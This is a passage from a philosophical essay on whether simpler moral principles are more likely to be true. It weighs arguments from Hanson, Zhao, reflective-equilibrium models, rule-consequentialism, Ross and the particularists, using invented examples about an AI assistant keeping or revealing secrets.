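They name description length as one possible penalty, although in their experiments they penalised the number of characters changed from the original rule. With a varied panel of readers, *Do what is right* would no longer win for being short, because the readers would disagree about what it requires. The result depends on who is on the panel, and Dong and colleagues stress that this is true of their own measure. In the town, every reader would agree on what *Tell a husband whatever his wife confides* requires, so the rule would score 0 for disagreement. *Do what is right* would also score 0 on cases about wives and husbands.

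## Arguments that simpler principles are more likely to be true

The rule *Tell a husband whatever his wife confides* is short, easy to apply and good at predicting the moral judgments of people in the town it comes from, but it is wrong. Anyone who thinks simpler principles are more likely to be morally correct therefore needs a reason other than prediction and ease of use, and philosophers have proposed several.

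### When verdicts are unreliable

One argument for simpler principles is that our moral intuitions contain errors. In *Why Health Is Not Special*, Robin Hanson (2002) compares moral reasoning to fitting a curve to points, where the points are intuitions about particular cases and the curve is a set of principles. A complicated curve can pass through nearly all the points, while a simple one misses many. But if the points are inaccurate, a small bump in them is probably an error that the curve should not follow. Hanson concludes that the more error we expect in our intuitions, the simpler the principles we should prefer.

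The argument needs three premises:

1. Some verdicts are wrong.
2. Before anyone looks at the verdicts, a simpler principle set is more probable than a complicated one.
3. The wrong verdicts are scattered and have no pattern of their own.

Hanson ranks principle sets by multiplying each set's prior probability by the probability that people would give the verdicts they did if the set were correct. If every verdict has the same chance e of being wrong, matching one more verdict multiplies the second probability by (1 − e)/e. The table gives this factor in bits and compares it with the 25 bits that a longer exception takes in the invented code.

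| Chance that a verdict is wrong | Evidence from one more matching verdict | Extra matches that justify a 25-bit exception |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2 bits | 6 |
| 20% | 2.0 bits | 13 |
| 40% | 0.58 bits | 43 |

So a drafter who expects more mistakes should demand more evidence for each exception, as Hanson claims. But the 25 bits come from the assumption that simpler sets are more probable to begin with. If the sets with and without the exception started out equally probable, a single extra match would favour the exception at any error rate below one half. Expecting mistakes therefore only strengthens an existing preference for simplicity. Hanson does not argue for that preference in this essay and just notes that prior probabilities usually favour simpler models.

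Hanson distrusts the widespread feeling that health care needs moral rules of its own. He thinks that people evolved to care for sick allies largely to show loyalty, and that this origin makes the feeling suspect. He looks for two signs of error in an intuition, an origin in historical accident and a hidden bias toward the person who holds it or that person's group. An example of such bias is the old conviction that slaveholders should protect slaves from a freedom they could not manage. Hanson would give less weight to intuitions about health care, fit principles to cases in other areas, and extend those principles to health. He grants that this could lead as far as utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being.

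This doubt simplifies the principles only in the area under suspicion, where fewer trustworthy cases remain to fit. It also depends on an evolutionary account that Hanson developed himself, in a field where he says no overall account is widely accepted. A drafter can still use his two signs without accepting that account, for instance by giving less weight to verdicts from reviewers who stand to gain from them.

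### Kant's exception for husbands

An exception can also bring a prejudice into a theory that would otherwise exclude it. In *Moral Overfitting*, Audrey Powers takes an example from Kant, who held that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. This principle doesn't distinguish between men and women, yet Kant also accepted that husbands were superior to their wives. A theory that implied both would need a special clause about husbands added to the general principle.

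Powers doesn't claim that Kant reasoned this way, but thinks the resulting theory is overfitted. People around Kant found unequal marriage unremarkable, and the clause makes the theory match their view. The clause also affects cases that nobody was thinking about, because it implies that unequal incomes and women's unequal place in public life are acceptable. Powers adds that a theory which accepts such clauses freely can fit anything, so its fit doesn't count in its favor. It also can't help its author notice that some of the verdicts were bad.

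According to Powers, ethicists run this risk constantly. They propose a principle, find a case where it gives an unwelcome answer, and revise the principle, much as the drafters did with the rule about secrets. The best-known cases involve a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. The index of a 2022 book by the philosopher Frances Kamm lists 25 cases under "trolley problem", many with variations.

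Even so, Powers would use simplicity only to break ties between theories that are otherwise equal, because a more complicated theory may explain more or cover more cases. Scientists' checks are also hard to apply to moral theories. It is unclear which moral cases an ethicist should hold back for testing, or whether there are enough good ones to spare. A theory's wrong answer about a trolley problem is harder to spot than a wrong weather forecast.

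Powers recommends screening the cases used to test moral theories instead of trimming the principles. On this approach, ethicists should be most willing to revise a theory over cases that one simple rule can generate and that all call for the same kind of moral evaluation. The rule "Someone can harm one person to save many" generates the original trolley case and the case of pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. It does not obviously generate Kamm's Tractor Case, in which a deadly tractor is also heading for the five and the body of the one person would stop it. If a theory implies something odd about that case, Powers thinks the mistake may have been testing the theory on it.

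This screening would treat the secrets rule better than a frequency filter does. The generating rule "Someone asks for secrecy, and keeping the secret would hurt a person" produces the case of the girl with the painkillers however rarely it occurs, so the drafters would still have to deal with it. But Powers offers no exact test for when a generating rule is too complicated, and concedes that some odd cases may matter a great deal.

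### Mistakes that everyone makes

A length penalty would probably not have removed the clause about husbands. Suppose Kant's neighbours gave verdicts on 400 cases and sided with the husband in all 40 where a husband and wife disagreed. Suppose also that Kant's general principle matches the other 360 verdicts but misses these 40. Listing the 40 errors takes about 188 bits, while the clause takes 25. Even a drafter who expects a fifth of all verdicts to be wrong needs only 13 extra matches to justify a 25-bit clause, and this clause adds 40.

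The argument from unreliable verdicts fails here because the mistakes are systematic. A learner can average out random mistakes, which point in different directions, but a shared prejudice produces the same mistake in every case of the same kind, which looks exactly like a rule. In the town, the prejudice can even be the whole rule, with no exception to reveal it. Powers could identify the clause about husbands as a fault because Kant already had a more general principle that conflicted with it, and there were good reasons to accept that principle. Simplicity can expose a prejudice only when such a principle is already available.

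Hanson allows that errors in neighbouring cases can be correlated, and that people who expect different kinds of error will end up with different principles. But then someone has to decide which patterns in the verdicts come from error and which reflect moral truth.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that a preference for simplicity can't make this decision. They asked whether an observer who sees everything a person does can work out what the person wants. The person's behaviour comes from two things: her values, which Armstrong and Mindermann represent as a score for each outcome, and her way of turning values into actions, which may be irrational. The observer sees only the behaviour, which many combinations would explain equally well:

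- She is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she does.
- She has no values at all and acts from fixed habits.
- She is perfectly perverse, and always acts to defeat her own values.

More observations can't separate these explanations, because they all predict the same behaviour in everything she will ever do, and a simplicity prior can't separate them either. Once someone has described the behaviour, a short, fixed set of instructions turns that description into any of the three explanations, so each is only slightly longer than the shortest possible one. The explanation we would consider sensible, with ordinary values and ordinary human failings, may well be longer because it has to describe both. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what counts as an error, which observation alone can't provide.

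The town's verdicts are ambiguous in the same way. Husbands may be entitled to know, with the reviewers judging well, or wives may be entitled to privacy, with the reviewers judging badly whenever a husband asks. Both explanations predict every verdict, but the second has to describe a bias as well as a rule, so a simplicity prior favours the first. Hanson's signs of error are assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind. If most of the reviewers turn out to be husbands, we have a reason to distrust their verdicts about wives, but no reason to prefer shorter rules.

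### Whether simplicity is a sign of truth in general

The assumption that simple principles start out more probable still needs a defence. The usual defence is that scientists prefer simple theories and have succeeded by doing so. In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, Huemer (2009) reviews four accounts of why parsimony is a virtue in science. He applies each to two philosophical disputes where people appeal to parsimony, one over physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and one over nominalism, the view that there are no abstract objects such as numbers. He finds that none extends naturally to either dispute, and suggests that in typical philosophical contexts, a preference for theories that posit fewer things has no evidential value.

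One argument, based on likelihood, is that a simple theory usually fits fewer possible observations than a complicated one, so observations that match it confirm it more strongly. Michael Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, develops a moral argument of this kind from work by Elliott Sober and Hans Reichenbach. If two students hand in the same essay, it is much more probable that they worked together than that each happened to write it alone. Similarly, one principle that explains many moral judgements is more probable, other things being equal, than many unconnected principles that happen to produce them.

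Suppose people judge ten kinds of act wrong, such as injuring someone, breaking a promise and failing to return a kindness. One explanation is that there are ten separate duties. Zhao points out that these duties could have existed in any combination, so only one of 2^10, or 1,024, combinations matches what people believe. Another explanation is that an act is wrong because it has one particular feature, such as causing suffering. If there are 20 candidate features and one of them yields all ten judgements, the chance of a match is 1 in 20. The evidence then favours the single feature by about 51 to 1.

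Zhao also considers the case where judgements may be mistaken and a simple principle conflicts with some of them. The table extends the invented example to this case, comparing the suffering principle, as one of 20 candidates, with the hypothesis of ten separate duties.

| Judgements that conflict with the suffering principle | Each judgement has a 10% chance of being wrong | Each has a 30% chance of being wrong |
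|---|---|---|
| None | 18 to 1 for suffering | 1.4 to 1 for suffering |
| One | 2 to 1 for suffering | 1.6 to 1 for separate duties |
| Two | 4.5 to 1 for separate duties | 3.8 to 1 for separate duties |

On Zhao's account, people with little confidence in ordinary moral judgements have more reason to accept a simple theory that contradicts them. In this example that holds only up to a point, because doubt weakens the evidence from matches as well as from conflicts. The suffering principle conflicts with one judgement in ten, so its case is strongest when the expected error rate is 10 per cent, and further doubt weakens it. When the judgements are very unreliable, they provide little evidence for either hypothesis, and the result depends mainly on the prior probabilities.

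The figure of 1 in 1,024 also depends on each judgement being equally likely to go either way. Someone who finds it obvious that injuring people is wrong never thought the other combinations equally likely. For her, the hypothesis of separate duties predicts the ten judgements about as well as the suffering principle does. Zhao makes a related point about W. D. Ross, who thought several basic duties were self-evident and so had little reason to give any of them up for a simpler theory.

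A further problem is that the simplest theory doesn't always make the riskiest predictions. In *Theoretical virtues and the methodological analogy between science and metaphysics*, Brenner (2023) points out that for any finite evidence, some very complicated theory entails exactly that evidence. A list of the ten judgements, taken as a theory, predicts them with certainty and so has a higher likelihood than the suffering principle. We reject such a list because it is too complicated, and Brenner infers that simplicity must already count in the prior probability. He defends this view against several objections but isn't sure that any positive argument for it succeeds. He thinks we may be justified in accepting it without one.

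Arithmetic gives limited support to the claim that simpler principles are more likely to be true. Sufficiently long principle sets must have very low probabilities, because there are infinitely many possible sets, only finitely many of any given length, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. But this doesn't determine how long "sufficiently long" is, so a prior can still favour a set of 300 rules over a set of three. It also applies only to individual sets. Even if each set of 300 rules were less probable than each set of three, it could still be probable that the true set has about 300 rules, because there are so many more sets of that size.

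Another scientific reason to prefer simplicity is that complicated models fit noise, as the drafters' rule with eleven exceptions did. The philosopher James McIntyre accepts this for science but argues that philosophical data are not significantly noisy in the relevant sense. Whether moral verdicts are noisy depends on where they come from. A tired reviewer who misreads a question adds noise, and so does a panel whose members answer differently from week to week. But a philosopher who thinks it wrong to push the man off the bridge will probably think so again tomorrow. If she is mistaken, her mistake is consistent, and anyone who overrules her in favor of a simpler theory does so without evidence of random error.

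Bradley (2018), in *Philosophers Should Prefer Simpler Theories*, argues against Huemer that his reasons for preferring simplicity in science also apply in philosophy. But Bradley concentrates on the same two disputes, about the mind and about abstract objects, so a drafter of moral principles can't simply adopt his conclusion. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, replies to Huemer and to Sober, who had reached a similar negative conclusion. He argues that two of the reasons for simplicity do hold when philosophers reconstruct a social practice that has norms. That case is closer to morality, but a faithful reconstruction of the town's practice would include the rule about husbands.

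On an alternative view, a moral theory is better for having unifying power, meaning that it accounts for many judgements together, and simplicity is not itself a virtue. For example, a 21-word rule about keeping secrets that also explains when secrecy lapses unifies more than *Keep secrets*, which is simpler but accounts for little. If unifying power is what matters, a length penalty measures the wrong thing, but it will often give the right result, because a theory that needs a clause for every case is long and unifies nothing.

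These arguments are about the simplicity of a theory, not the number of words used to state it. Zhao calls a theory simple if it has few basic principles and uses few basic moral concepts. Utilitarianism has one basic principle, but applying it to a particular case can take forbiddingly complex calculations, so utilitarians since John Stuart Mill have recommended more convenient secondary rules for everyday use. A drafter could be convinced that one principle underlies all of morality and still write a very long document to help a model apply it.

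Zhao's argument also assumes that there are moral truths for a theory to match. If there are none, simplicity can't make a theory more likely to be true, and the case for simplicity needs another basis. Zhao considers convenience as an alternative but finds it weak. People make most everyday moral judgements quickly and without effort, even though nobody can state neatly what those judgements depend on, while a simple theory such as utilitarianism can be much harder to use. There is also no common unit for weighing a gain in convenience against a loss of fit with people's existing judgements.

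Another basis is fairness. Shelly Kagan rejects "dangling distinctions", meaning distinctions whose moral relevance no broader principle explains. A slaveholder might find that a principle based on skin colour matches his intuitions perfectly, but nothing deeper explains why skin colour should matter. The same test would remove the clauses about the tennis club and husbands but keep the exception for danger to life, which the importance of life explains. Zhao replies that people accept many dangling distinctions even on reflection, such as the one between doing harm and allowing it. Still, asking for the reason behind an exception gives better results in these examples than counting its words.

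### Reflective equilibrium as a score

Many ethicists would deny that moral judgements are fixed data that principles must fit. They favour reflective equilibrium, a method that Nelson Goodman proposed and John Rawls named. Someone using it starts with judgements about a topic, looks for principles that account for them, gives up some judgements that fit badly, and keeps adjusting both until nothing changes. This suggests another argument for simplicity. If the method produces justified moral beliefs and favours simple principles, justified moral beliefs will tend to involve simple principles.

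Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a formal model that a computer can run. The model begins with a fixed pool of sentences and the logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a set of sentences that she uses as principles. Each combination gets a score:

score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

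Account is highest when the principles imply all the commitments and nothing else. Faithfulness falls when she gives up judgements that she started with. Systematicity penalises the number of principles relative to how much they imply:

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences they imply)²

The implied sentences include the principles themselves. Five principles that imply only seven sentences have a systematicity of 0.67, while five that imply 70 have 0.997. So a long list of principles can still score high if it implies many sentences. A theory with one principle always gets the maximum of 1, even if it implies almost nothing else.

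Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the model with seven abstract sentences, two of which can serve as general principles. Their third example fits the secrets case if we fill in the sentences as follows. *Keep every secret* implies keeping quiet about a surprise party, a nurse who steals her patients' drugs, and the address of a man in hiding. It also forbids telling the father about the overdose. *Prevent serious harm* implies reporting the nurse, keeping the man's address secret, telling the father, and calling an ambulance for a stranger. The person starts with five judgements: keep quiet about the party, the nurse and the address, tell the father, and call the ambulance.

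In each row of the table, she ends up accepting exactly what her principles imply, so account is 1 throughout.

| Principles | Starting judgements given up | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five, one for each judgement | None | 0.673 | 1 | 0.820 |
| *Prevent serious harm* and *Keep quiet about the party* | Nurse | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| *Prevent serious harm* | Nurse, party | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |
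| *Keep every secret* | Father, ambulance | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

In the simulation, the person reaches the pair of principles in the second row and then drops the one about the party, because systematicity has more weight than account. No principle then supports her judgement about the party, so she gives that up too, although it is harmless and perfectly good. Both steps depend on the weights. If systematicity had a weight of 0.45 and faithfulness 0.20, she would still drop the principle but keep the judgement. With weights of 0.45 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.20 for faithfulness, she would keep both principles.

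Two results tie for best. In one, the assistant tells the girl's father, and in the other, it says nothing. The simulation breaks such ties at random. If the person instead begins with the judgement that the assistant should not tell the father, *Keep every secret* wins outright. The emphasis on simplicity has then turned one poor starting judgement into a general policy.

In larger tests, Beisbart and colleagues found that the step-by-step process reached the highest possible score for 95 per cent of 500 random sets of starting judgements and 88 per cent of 500 random variations of the weights. The process is good at finding high scores, but the score doesn't measure truth, so the tests can't show whether a high-scoring theory is more likely to be correct. Beisbart and colleagues present the results as evidence that the method is coherent. They leave open whether the method fixes the weights,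 the weights depend on the topic, or each person may choose her own.

Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium only tidies up whatever prejudices a person starts with. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel tested this complaint by comparing a model of reflective equilibrium with two deliberately conservative procedures across 11,250 simulated set-ups. One procedure finds a minimal set of principles behind the starting judgements and then makes the judgements fit it exactly. The other keeps the starting judgements if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random. For some weights, mostly those that emphasised account and systematicity, the model did better than these procedures on measures such as how far it moved from the starting point and whether it removed inconsistencies.

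So an emphasis on simplicity can make people change their minds more, but the simulations don't address whether they change them for the better. In the table, the model corrected the judgement about the nurse when it chose one principle and reversed the judgement about the father when it chose the other, and the changes were equally large. In the town, where the judgements are already consistent and a short rule implies them, the model would change them little, if at all.

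In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024), Freivogel and Cacean later compared four versions of the model and found that the results depended crucially on details such as the weights and the size of the sentence pool. They drew no general conclusion about how well the versions perform. They also examined replacements for the systematicity formula because of its shortcomings, and analysed how often the model ends in a trivial state with one commitment and one principle.

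The model counts principles but treats each one as a single sentence without internal structure, so a rule with eleven exceptions counts the same as *Keep every secret*. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving complicated principles and words like "grue" out of the sentence pool. That would work, but someone would have to decide which principles are simple before the model starts. The preference for simplicity in the argument from reflective equilibrium therefore comes from the modelers' choice of pool and weights.

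### Moral codes that people have to learn

All these arguments treat simplicity as at best evidence that a moral principle is true, but for rule-consequentialists it can be part of what makes a principle true. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), and Brad Hooker, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), held roughly that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the moral code that would have the best results if nearly everyone learned it. Both count the effort of teaching a code against it, which limits how complicated the best code can be. People have to learn the rules as children, remember them and apply them under pressure. They are also good at finding exceptions that suit them, so a code with many exceptions may work worse than a cruder one.

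To see how the limit works, suppose a code has to serve a million people and teaching each of them one more clause takes an hour. Adding that clause would take a million hours of teaching.

- The exception for danger to life would save 20 people, each with 40 years left. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 4.7 million hours of life, so the clause belongs in the code.
- A clause specifying when a pregnancy counts as public knowledge would spare 20,000 people ten hours of distress each, or 200,000 hours. That is less than the cost of teaching it, so the correct code leaves it out.

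Rule-consequentialism handles rare, serious cases better than the penalties that delete a rule for covering too few cases. Whether an exception belongs in the code depends on how much good it does, and one that applies to three people in 400 can do a great deal. Hooker's code also includes a general rule to prevent disasters, which is easy to teach and would cover the overdose without a separate clause.

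The most common objection is that the effort of teaching a rule seems relevant to what we should teach, not to what is right. Suppose a woman's brother asks her friend about her pregnancy in a situation the missing clause would have covered, and the friend can see that answering would do no harm. On this theory, answering may still be wrong, because a million people would each have had to spend an hour learning the exception. Other consequentialists accept the same simple code as a practical guide but say that the friend does nothing wrong by answering. If they are right, the effort of learning is a reason to use short rules, but the moral truth behind those rules may be arbitrarily complicated.

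Brandt and Hooker were writing about human learners. One way to apply their theory to an AI system is to hold it to the code that is best for people. How hard the rules are for the system to learn then makes no difference, and it should follow the same simple rules as people even though it could manage more complicated ones. The other way is to look for the code that would be best for AI systems to follow. Brandt's version is easier to apply this way, because he considered which code would be best for a particular society, while Hooker asked about a code for everyone everywhere.

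A separate code for AI systems could be much longer. A company trains a model once and runs many copies of it, so it doesn't have to spend the million hours. If its staff take 1,000 hours to write and test the clause about pregnancies, the clause saves 200 times as many hours as it took. The assistant would then have a duty that a human friend in the same conversation does not. People already accept a similar difference when they expect doctors to follow detailed confidentiality rules that don't bind their patients' friends.

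However, AI systems do have some learning costs. Anthropic worries that a narrow, unexplained rule can distort a model's conduct elsewhere, which would be one such cost. The conflicting verdicts that Liao and colleagues found with long lists of rules may be another. These costs might limit the length of the best code, but the limit would depend on the model, since better models may handle long lists better. On a rule-consequentialist view that counts the learner's costs, the morally correct code for an AI system could therefore change each time a company released a new model.

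People who use the assistant also have to learn something about its code. A woman deciding whether to confide in it needs to know whether it will tell her brother, and she can't easily find out if thousands of exceptions could apply. Training the model more efficiently doesn't reduce what people have to learn. She doesn't need to learn the whole code, though, only the clauses that affect her secret, and she could ask the assistant what they are before she tells it anything.

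## Arguments that correct principles are complex

Many moral philosophers think the search for one simple principle is a mistake. Some hold that several basic principles are correct and that people have to weigh them against one another in each case. Others hold that no finite set of principles is correct.

### Ross's separate duties

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, argues mainly against G. E. Moore's view that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. He imagines someone who could produce 1,000 units of good by keeping a promise, or 1,001 by breaking it to help another person he has promised nothing. Moore's principle requires breaking the promise. Ross thinks that on reflection few people would agree, and that only a much larger gain would justify breaking it.

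A follower of Moore can answer that breaking a promise also weakens people's trust in promises, and that this harm outweighs one extra unit of good. Ross replies that we can always raise the gain until it slightly exceeds this harm too, and one surplus unit still doesn't seem enough to justify breaking the promise. He also imagines two men dying alone together. If one broke a promise to the other, it wouldn't weaken anyone's trust, yet he still seems obliged to keep it.

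Ross concludes that several kinds of fact create duties. He lists keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning services, distributing happiness according to merit, making other people better off, improving oneself, and not harming others. He calls these prima facie duties. Each counts for or against an act, but what someone should actually do depends on every morally significant feature of the act, much as a body's movement depends on all the forces acting on it.

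Ross expected critics to call his list of duties unsystematic. He replied that "loyalty to the facts" matters more than a "hastily reached simplicity", and that he would welcome a better system if further reflection found one. He shortened the list himself by arguing that justice, beneficence and self-improvement all rest on a general duty to produce as much good as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) credits him with five basic duties, which also explain lesser ones. For example, lying is wrong partly because it injures the listener and partly because conversation involves an implicit promise to be truthful.

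Five simple rules take only 75 bits in the invented code for secrets, but they don't settle conflicts between them. Ross thinks that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help, and that promises, reparation and gratitude generally carry a lot of weight. Beyond this, he thinks there are no general rules for comparing duties, and that people have to rely on careful but fallible judgement.

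Whether he is right about that determines how far his theory can be compressed. Suppose that each of the five duties can bear on an act with any whole-number strength from −10 to +10, which gives 21⁵, or about four million, combinations. If each duty has a fixed weight and the weighted strengths add up, five weights of five bits each, or 25 bits in total, determine the answer for every combination. If the answers follow no pattern, a drafter needs one bit for each combination, or about four million bits, which is nearly 60 times the estimate for Claude's constitution.

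Ross's examples rule out a strict ranking of principles but are compatible with fixed weights. A promise with a fixed weight could outweigh one extra unit of good yet give way when someone can prevent a serious accident. A strict ranking would work like a decision list. If promises came first, people would have to keep trivial appointments while accident victims suffered, and if helping came first, one extra unit of good would cancel any promise. Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, lists the failure of strictly ranked rules among the thoughts that lead philosophers to give up on principles, though he doesn't give up on them himself.

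The argument also relies on people's convictions. Ross treats the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people as the data of ethics, and would reject one only if it conflicts with others that survive reflection better. In the town, this method might add to the list a wife's duty to have no secrets from her husband. But Ross allowed that historical study might expose some strong moral repulsions as relics of old taboos, an idea that resembles Hanson's search for suspect origins.

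### Features that change sides

Ross's duties always count in the same direction. A promise is always some reason to do what one promised, even when another duty outweighs it. Jonathan Dancy denies this in *Moral Reasons* (1993). Borrowing a book from a friend is normally a reason to give it back to her, but if it turns out that she stole it from a library, Dancy thinks the borrowing gives no reason at all to return it to her.

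Holism is the view that a reason for an action in one case may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humor can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason either way. The humor may no longer be a reason to make the remark if the remark is offensive, may be a reason only if the audience is receptive, and may be a stronger reason if the mood is too sombre.

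If the assistant has promised a kidnapper not to reveal where he is holding someone, Ross would say that the promise carries some weight but the danger to the victim outweighs it, while Dancy could say that this promise carries no weight. Both would have the assistant tell the police, so drafters could not tell from a list of verdicts which of them is right.

Dancy's particularism goes further than holism by denying that moral thought depends on a supply of principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes as "at best crutches". Berker's *Particular Reasons* summarises the position as holding that not even 207 basic principles would be enough. If so, a principle set will go wrong somewhere no matter how many clauses are added.

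Holism alone doesn't lead to this conclusion, because the conditions under which a feature counts may follow a finite rule, as Pekka Väyrynen, and Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, have pointed out. A drafter could write that funniness counts in favour of a remark if the audience is receptive and the remark offends nobody. If each of Ross's five duties needed three such conditions, the list would grow from 75 bits to 225, still shorter than set B.

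A particularist needs the conditions on a principle to go on without end. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the main motive for this view: exceptions to principles are common, and exceptions to exceptions are not unusual. This is good evidence for long principle sets but much weaker evidence for endless ones, because any number of exceptions found so far is compatible with a finite list.

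Dancy replies that even if some finite set of principles matched every case, the match would be a "cosmic accident". This matters to a drafter because she can check only some cases, and an accidental match in those gives her little reason to expect a match in the next one.

Particularists and their opponents usually accept that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. It follows that a table exists that lists every possible situation with its correct answer. Both sides agree that this table is not a principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. In terms of description length, the table is the uncompressed data, and particularism becomes the claim that nothing much shorter gives all the right answers.

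Particularists also tend to deny that any finite formula turns the reasons in a case into a verdict. This would rule out giving Ross's duties fixed weights. Berker objects that it also makes it hard to understand what a reason is. Particularists explain a reason as something that counts in favour of an act, but it is unclear what "counts" means if reasons do not combine in any systematic way.

### Learning from finitely many cases

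Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that morality must have a pattern that can be stated. Their *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000, begins with the example of a broken promise. We judge breaking the promise wrong, then right when we learn that it was necessary to save a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept such reversals, but they object to the idea that nothing systematic lies behind them.

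The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People learn words such as "right" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply these words to new cases in ways that others understand.
3. They couldn't do this unless the examples had something in common that carries over to new cases.
4. What people go on is descriptive information, such as who promised what and who died, so the common element is a pattern in the descriptive facts, and someone could state it.

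John McDowell has suggested that moral concepts may be "shapeless" at the descriptive level. Cruel acts, for example, may have nothing in common except that they are cruel. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on particularism and generalism distinguishes two versions of this claim. In the first, no descriptive pattern is part of the meaning of "cruel", but someone who knew all the cruel acts could still discover one. In the second, there is no pattern to discover. Particularists need the second version, which is much harder to establish.

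Even if a pattern exists, its description may be extremely long. An eight-billion-parameter language model learned from a finite amount of text and can produce judgments about cases that nobody has described before. Its parameters encode whatever pattern it follows, but nobody could use them as a principle set. The fourth step doesn't show whether the pattern can be written on a page.

The argument is also about how people use moral words. Children in the town learn "disloyal" by hearing it applied to a finite number of wives, and they reliably apply it to the next one. The pattern they learn is real, and it includes the mistake about wives.

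Gilbert Harman challenges the third step in *Moral particularism and transduction* (2005). He asks whether someone can be justified in a particular moral judgement without first accepting, even tacitly, an exceptionless general principle. In transduction, a method from statistical learning theory, a learner uses judged cases to decide particular new cases directly, rather than using them to choose a general rule and then applying it. Harman reports that this can work better than generalising first, and argues that it can therefore be reasonable in morality too.

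In an invented example, reviewers rate secrets from 1 to 10 by how much harm silence would do. The panel has said to keep secrets rated 1 and 2 and to reveal those rated 9 and 10. An ordinary learner might put a cutoff halfway between 2 and 9, at 5.5, and reveal any secret rated 6. A transductive learner could instead look at old and new cases together and put the cutoff in the widest gap between ratings.

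| New secrets to judge | Widest gap between 2 and 9 | Decision on the secret rated 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | between 6 and 9 | keep |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | between 2 and 5 | reveal |

The same secret can get a different decision depending on which other secrets arrived with it, so no fixed rule maps a case to its verdict. This can be a sensible way to guess where the panel would draw the line, but it can't describe moral truth, since whether someone may reveal a secret surely doesn't depend on what other people confided that week.

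The transductive learner still has to assume that a single cutoff separates the two kinds of secret. Harman and Kulkarni make the same point about ordinary learning: without limits on the rules considered, past cases allow every possible conclusion about new ones. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved in 1968 that, under mild conditions, a learner who picks the best-fitting rule will approach the best available error rate on any source of cases if and only if the class of rules has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For rules that set a single cutoff, it is one, because no cutoff can reveal the milder of two secrets and keep the graver one.

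Part of Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument still holds. If people judge new cases reliably, their verdicts must follow some pattern, and they must have expected some patterns more than others while learning. But people may have the right expectations without being able to state them. A finite VC dimension also doesn't mean that the rules are short, since it measures how many labellings a class of rules can produce.

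McKeever and Ridge argue that a person who reliably judges a full range of new situations must at least implicitly grasp a finite set of reasons and the conditions that cancel or enable them. Critics reply that moral skill might not extend that far and could fail in an entirely new situation. That seems realistic for people, and probably for language models too.

If Harman is right, a collection of judged cases may guide an assistant better than rules extracted from those cases. A penalty per word would count heavily against such a collection, since each example takes many words and adds no rule.

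### When the longer rule is more probable

Logic gives another reason to doubt that short rules are more likely to be true. Compare three rules about lying:

- *Never lie.*
- *Never lie, except perhaps to save a life.* This withholds a verdict on lies that save a life.
- *Never lie, except to save a life, when lying is permissible.* This reverses the verdict on them.

*Never lie* entails the longer rule *Never lie, except perhaps to save a life*, which forbids only some of the same lies. The longer rule is therefore at least as probable as the short one, whatever anyone believes about lying.

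Under a simplicity prior, *Never lie, except perhaps to save a life* is at least as probable as *Never lie*, even though it takes longer to state. The prior divides probability among rival principle sets that each give an answer in every case, so at most one can be entirely correct. The rule with "perhaps" leaves the life-saving cases open, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete rules that agree with it about ordinary lies, including *Never lie*. If *Never lie* takes 15 bits in an invented code and the rule with "perhaps" takes 30, it would be a mistake to assign the longer rule a probability of 2^(−30) and conclude that the shorter one is 32,768 times as probable.

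The reversing rule is a rival to *Never lie* because the two can't both be true. Suppose that lies to save a life are either all wrong or all permissible, and that there is a 90 per cent chance that ordinary lies are always wrong. The probabilities of the three rules then depend on how likely life-saving lies are to be wrong if ordinary ones are.

| Chance that life-saving lies are wrong too | *Never lie* | *Except perhaps to save a life* | *Except to save a life, when lying is permissible* |
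|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The rule that withholds a verdict is always at least as probable as either of the other two. Logic doesn't settle whether *Never lie* is more probable than the reversing rule, and the answer depends on what we think about saving lives. The exception about the girl with the painkillers requires the assistant to speak, so it is a reversal and this argument doesn't support it.

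Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that simpler hypotheses are less probable. The claim that planets move in circles is simpler than the claim that they move in ellipses, but it is less probable because a circle is a special kind of ellipse. Popper valued simple hypotheses because they rule out more and are therefore easier to refute. He thought scientists should test them first without believing that they are likely to be true. This is good advice when a failed test wastes only an astronomer's time, but an assistant that tests *Never lie* by telling a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding would do harm.

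Drafters also have to give up some probability that a principle is true in order to provide guidance. *Never lie, except perhaps sometimes* is almost certainly true, but it is almost useless because it leaves every case to the executor.

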